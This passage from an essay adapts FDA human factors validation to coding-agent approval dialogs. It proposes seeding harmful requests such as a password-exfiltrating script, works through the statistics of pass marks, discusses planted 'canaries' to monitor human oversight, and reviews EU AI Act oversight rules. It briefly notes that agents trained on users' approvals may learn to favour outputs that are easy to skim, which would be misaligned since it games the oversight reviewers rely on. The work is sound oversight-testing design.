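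During the test, participants use the device as independently as they would at work or at home. They don't think aloud, because people don't normally narrate their decisions. They may consult the instructions, but nobody tells them to. They get the same training customers will get, and the test takes place some time afterward, so that they forget some of it, as customers would.

The company defines success for each task in advance. Observers record use errors, close calls and signs of confusion, then interview each participant about the causes. In an invented example from the guidance, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In the interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The company redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

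The last step is to judge the remaining risk. A serious error may remain only if the company can't practicably reduce it further and the benefits of the device outweigh the remaining risk. FDA doesn't accept a promise to fix the problem in the next version, or extra training or instructions without new data showing that they work. Its example of an acceptable remaining risk is people who don't disinfect a finger before a blood sugar test. They had read the warning and understood the danger, but said "that's just not how I do it".

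A developer who approves commands without reading them might say the same, but the agent's maker can still reduce that risk. In another example from the guidance, which is closer to approval fatigue, a user ignores an overheating warning because earlier warnings were false. The first remedy listed is to reduce the false alarms.

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), which its staff explained at a town hall in July, took effect on August 1. It sorts submissions into three categories, and only the third has to include validation results. The category determines what a company sends to FDA, not how it should design the test. Two days later, FDA revised its main human factors guidance, mostly to update definitions. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the core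 expectations for validation testing stayed the same.

### A protocol for a coding agent

The following protocol adapts this method to a coding agent's approval dialog. Nobody has tried it yet.

The test probably needs separate results for three groups of users: professional developers, people who build software with an agent but can't read code, and engineers whose agents have access to live systems. The first two groups differ in what they understand, and the third can do far more damage with one approval.

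Each participant works with the agent for four days and answers about 50 requests a day.

| Type of request | Number in four days | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 184 | Run the tests |
| Harmless but unusual | 12 | Delete a folder that contains only generated files |
| Harmful | 4 | Run a script that sends the password file to a stranger |

Two of the four harmful requests come among the first ten requests of a day and two among the last ten, on randomly chosen days. This allows each participant's early and late responses to be compared, whereas Anthropic's experiment with developers compared different people. The harmful requests also swap positions between participants, so that a difficult one doesn't always come late.

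The unusual but harmless requests show whether people recognize harm or refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Some should use exactly the same command as a harmful request. For instance, the effect of `make clean` depends on the project, so half of the participants could see it in a project where it is harmless and half in one where it is harmful.

Participants use their own permission settings, including any allow rules. Many Claude Code users have rules that cover almost any command, so removing these rules would mean testing a product those people don't use. If a rule lets a harmful script run without a prompt, the researchers record this separately, because the product failed to protect the participant even though the participant didn't misread a dialog.

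Participants should also have something to lose. They could work on a copy of one of their own projects and keep whatever they finish, with a bonus for completing the work on time. Before the sessions, the researchers replace all real passwords with worthless ones and keep a hidden backup. Participants agree in advance that the study will withhold some details and simulate some events, and an ethics board reviews the plan.

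Until the end, participants know only that the study is about how people work with coding agents. Software inserts the harmful requests, so the staff who talk to participants don't know when one will appear. The people who later classify the recordings don't know whether a request came early or late.

Anthropic kept its experiment safe by changing only the text of the prompt, so a careful participant who opened the script would find nothing wrong with it. This protocol uses a real harmful script but runs it on an isolated machine where every outgoing connection ends at a dummy server, so participants can investigate a request in every way the product allows.

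### What to measure and when to ask

The two main results are the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate. Researchers should report the legitimate rate separately for ordinary and unusual requests, since the combined rate could be high if participants approved all 184 ordinary requests but refused all 12 unusual ones. A participant who approves a harmful script but interrupts it before it sends out the password has had a close call.

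The researchers must wait until the fourth day is over to ask about comprehension, because the questions would reveal the purpose of the test. By then, participants will have forgotten most of the requests, so the researchers show them recordings and ask what they expected each command to do. Some participants will have refused a harmful request for an irrelevant reason, such as wanting to finish something else first. They might still make a use error the next time they see such a request.

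Recovery needs its own task, because participants who refuse all four harmful requests have nothing to recover from. In the last hour, a harmful command starts under an allow rule for every participant. Observers record whether participants notice it, whether they can stop it, and whether they replace the stolen passwords and restore the deleted files. FDA advises against timing tasks unless speed affects the outcome, which it does here.

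The interviews then go through every error and close call. The same error can have very different causes, as these invented answers show.

| Participant's explanation | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "I thought it was one of our own scripts." | The dialog doesn't show that the agent wrote the script | Show the script's origin and test again |
| "I was typing and pressed Enter." | "Yes" is preselected | Preselect nothing and test again |
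| "These are always fine." | Too many harmless prompts | Remove prompts and test again |
| "I assumed the passwords were fake." | The test was unrealistic | Make the test more realistic |

FDA calls errors like the last one test artifacts. It accepts that explanation for some errors, but if many participants attribute their errors to the test, the company may need to repeat it under more realistic conditions.

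### What a test with no errors proves

Suppose 15 people each answer one harmful request and all of them refuse. If the true unsafe approval rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^15. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For n people without an error, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 15 participants approves the harmful request, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent requires 59 participants with no errors, and showing that it is below 1 percent requires 299.

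However, fifteen people are enough to expose a bad dialog. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 24 percent of unsafe requests even with the best of the four dialogs. At that rate, the chance that all 15 people would refuse an unsafe request is less than 2 percent.

Requiring zero errors can also cause a good dialog to fail. If the true error rate is 1 percent, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of 59 people will approve the harmful request and the dialog will fail. A larger test can allow a few errors and still show that the error rate is below 5 percent.

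| Errors allowed | People needed | Chance that a dialog with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The company has to choose a row before the test starts. If it began with 59 people and added more each time somebody made an error, it would have several chances to pass a bad dialog.

### Four answers from one person

The protocol gives each participant four harmful requests, so 15 people would produce 60 answers. These answers are not independent, because someone who approves one harmful request without reading it is likely to approve the next one too. Treating them as answers from 60 different people would wrongly put the upper bound just below 5 percent.

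In an extreme case, 10 percent of users approve everything and the others catch every harmful request. The unsafe approval rate is 10 percent, twice the limit. But a group of 15 people will include no one who approves everything 21 percent of the time, and all 60 answers will then be correct. If the answers were independent, all 60 would be correct only 0.2 percent of the time at the same 10 percent rate.

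Statisticians describe the similarity of one person's answers with a number ρ, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If k people each answer m requests, their answers contain about as much information as

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ at 0.3, the 60 answers are worth about 32, and the upper bound is roughly 9 percent. With ρ at 1, they are worth 15. Anthropic's experiment can't provide a value for ρ because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

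The simplest solution is to count only one answer per person toward the pass mark, such as the answer to the last harmful request. Each group then needs 59 people, or 177 in total, who would spend 708 working days on the test between them. The other three answers still help to find causes and to compare early requests with late ones. If 14 percent of people caught only the early request of a pair and 4 percent caught only the late one, the test would need about 140 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline.

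Adding participants can't make up for a narrow choice of harmful requests. A test with 299 developers and one malicious script would provide strong evidence about that script, but very little about a payment to the wrong supplier. The company should therefore take its harmful requests from different branches of the task analysis and from real incidents, and publish the requests with the results.

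### Examining causes or setting a pass mark

Medical validation tests don't normally have a numerical pass mark. FDA calls them "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise", intended to find the part of the interface that contributed to each error. This makes sense because the error rate in a simulation may not match the rate in real use, but a button that confuses people in the simulation will also confuse them in real use.

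A pass mark can even let a company ignore errors it could easily prevent. Suppose 2 of 124 people approve a harmful command because "yes" was preselected. The dialog passes by the table above, but the company has no good reason to keep "yes" preselected. If it examined the cause of each error, it would change the button after the first one.

But the makers of agents need to know how often errors happen as well as what causes them. An automatic check can answer the same requests, and a company can't decide whether a person should be able to overrule it without knowing how often each is wrong. Examining causes also gives no result when nobody makes an error, although a test with 15 people can easily miss a problem that affects one user in ten. It seems best to require the company to correct every error that has a feasible design remedy, however rare the error is, and then to require the final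 version to meet the pass mark.

The pass mark should depend on how much harm the company can tolerate. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who answers 50 requests a day gets about 11 harmful ones a year. With an unsafe approval rate of 5 percent, a company with 100 developers would approve about 55 harmful requests a year. Reducing that to one a year would require a rate of about 0.09 percent, and proving that rate would take a test in which some 3,300 people made no errors. For actions that could do serious damage, making the damage impossible or reversible is more realistic than proving that people will always refuse.

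### Rare requests, suspicious participants and new models

Harmful requests make up 2 percent of the requests in the protocol, which is probably far more than in real use. If the share were 1 in 1,000, a participant would have to answer about 4,000 requests to see four harmful ones, which would take 80 working days at 50 requests a day. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, so the protocol probably makes the dialog look safer than it is. A dialog that fails the test will almost certainly do badly in real use, but one that passes could still fail there.

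The planted requests may change how participants behave. A participant who catches a malicious script on the first day has reason to read more carefully for the other three. To estimate this effect, the researchers could give some participants only the last harmful request. If this group approves it more often than the participants who received all the harmful requests, the earlier requests made those participants more careful.

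Another objection is that the agent may have changed by the time the test is over. In one of FDA's examples, a company improves the algorithm in its lesion-detection software but doesn't change the screens, so a short summary is enough for the submission. This reasoning doesn't transfer well to coding agents. The model writes the commands and often the descriptions in the dialog, so a new model can change what people read even if the interface stays the same. If it describes a harmful script more persuasively, the unsafe approval rate could rise immediately.

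Repeating a test of 708 working days for every new model isn't practical. According to *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026), if a change to a device affects critical tasks but the existing protections still work, FDA lets the company explain this instead of submitting a new validation test, provided it has objective evidence. For an agent, some of that evidence could come from monitoring people as they use it.

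### Planting errors in everyday work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output to see whether the person supervising the agent catches them. Employers could respond to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or retraining. This is a position paper, so it has no results on how well the method works with agents.

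Canaries, which are harmful requests that an employer plants among real ones, avoid some of the problems of a validation test because people work on their own projects, at their own pace, and the employer can keep planting canaries for as long as it likes. If the employer plants one per developer per month, about one in 900 of the requests each developer sees is a canary, which is close to the rate of real harmful requests assumed above.

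The 100 results a month are enough to detect a large change. If developers usually miss 20 percent of the canaries and a model update raises that to 38 percent, there is about an 80 percent chance that one month's results would reveal the rise. Smaller changes would take several months to detect.

The results are much less informative about individuals. A developer who misses 3 of 12 canaries in a year could have a true miss rate anywhere from 5 to 57 percent. Even someone who misses 10 percent in the long run has a 72 percent chance of missing at least one of the 12. A single miss is therefore a poor reason to retrain someone, and it could just as well be a reason to examine the dialog. If many developers miss the same canary, the employer should look for the cause in the interface first.

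Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for shorter review times and fewer disagreements with the agent. These signs are ambiguous because both would also appear if the agent had improved. A missed canary is more direct evidence, since the employer knows the request was harmful.

Monitoring how developers use the dialog is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to evaluate performance. Measures also tend to lose their value once they become targets. Developers rewarded for long review times can leave a dialog open while they do something else, and those rewarded for catching canaries can learn what canaries look like and warn one another. Reporting only team totals and changing the canaries often would reduce both problems.

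Planted requests need the same precautions as in the validation test. They must be harmless if someone approves them, and the developer should find out soon afterward what the request was. Because some developers may start to treat real attacks as drills, refusing a suspicious request should always be the right response, whether or not the request is a test.

Canaries could also protect the agent's training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if companies train agents on users' approvals, tired users may reward outputs that are easy to skim. When a developer misses a canary, the company could leave that developer's other approvals from the same period out of the training data.

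### What the law requires

The FDA's guidance makes nonbinding recommendations for medical devices, so it does not bind the maker of an ordinary coding agent. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a test of human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets credit. An agent that repairs a web shop would normally not be classified as high-risk.

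The law's current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to have suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who knew of security problems with agents were no more careful about approvals.

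The European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces the law's testing requirement. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must test that it meets the requirements in the section of the law that contains Articles 9 and 14. Article 14 itself doesn't mention a test with users. The test that Article 9 requires must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose.

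Together, the two articles are a good reason to measure whether people can oversee a system. An unsafe approval rate with a limit set in advance would be one such metric. But the law doesn't name this metric, set a limit or require human participants in the test. A provider could show that the stop button works and that the instructions explain automation bias, and argue that this meets the requirement. Neither the AI Act nor FDA's guidance explicitly requires a test with seeded harmful requests.

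These requirements don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the law, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products. Providers will also have to monitor their systems after sale. The law firm Steptoe notes that the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. These could recommend planted errors.

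Technical standards could make the testing requirement more specific. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. By October 2026, only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The others were in development, so they could still include a test of whether people catch harmful actions.
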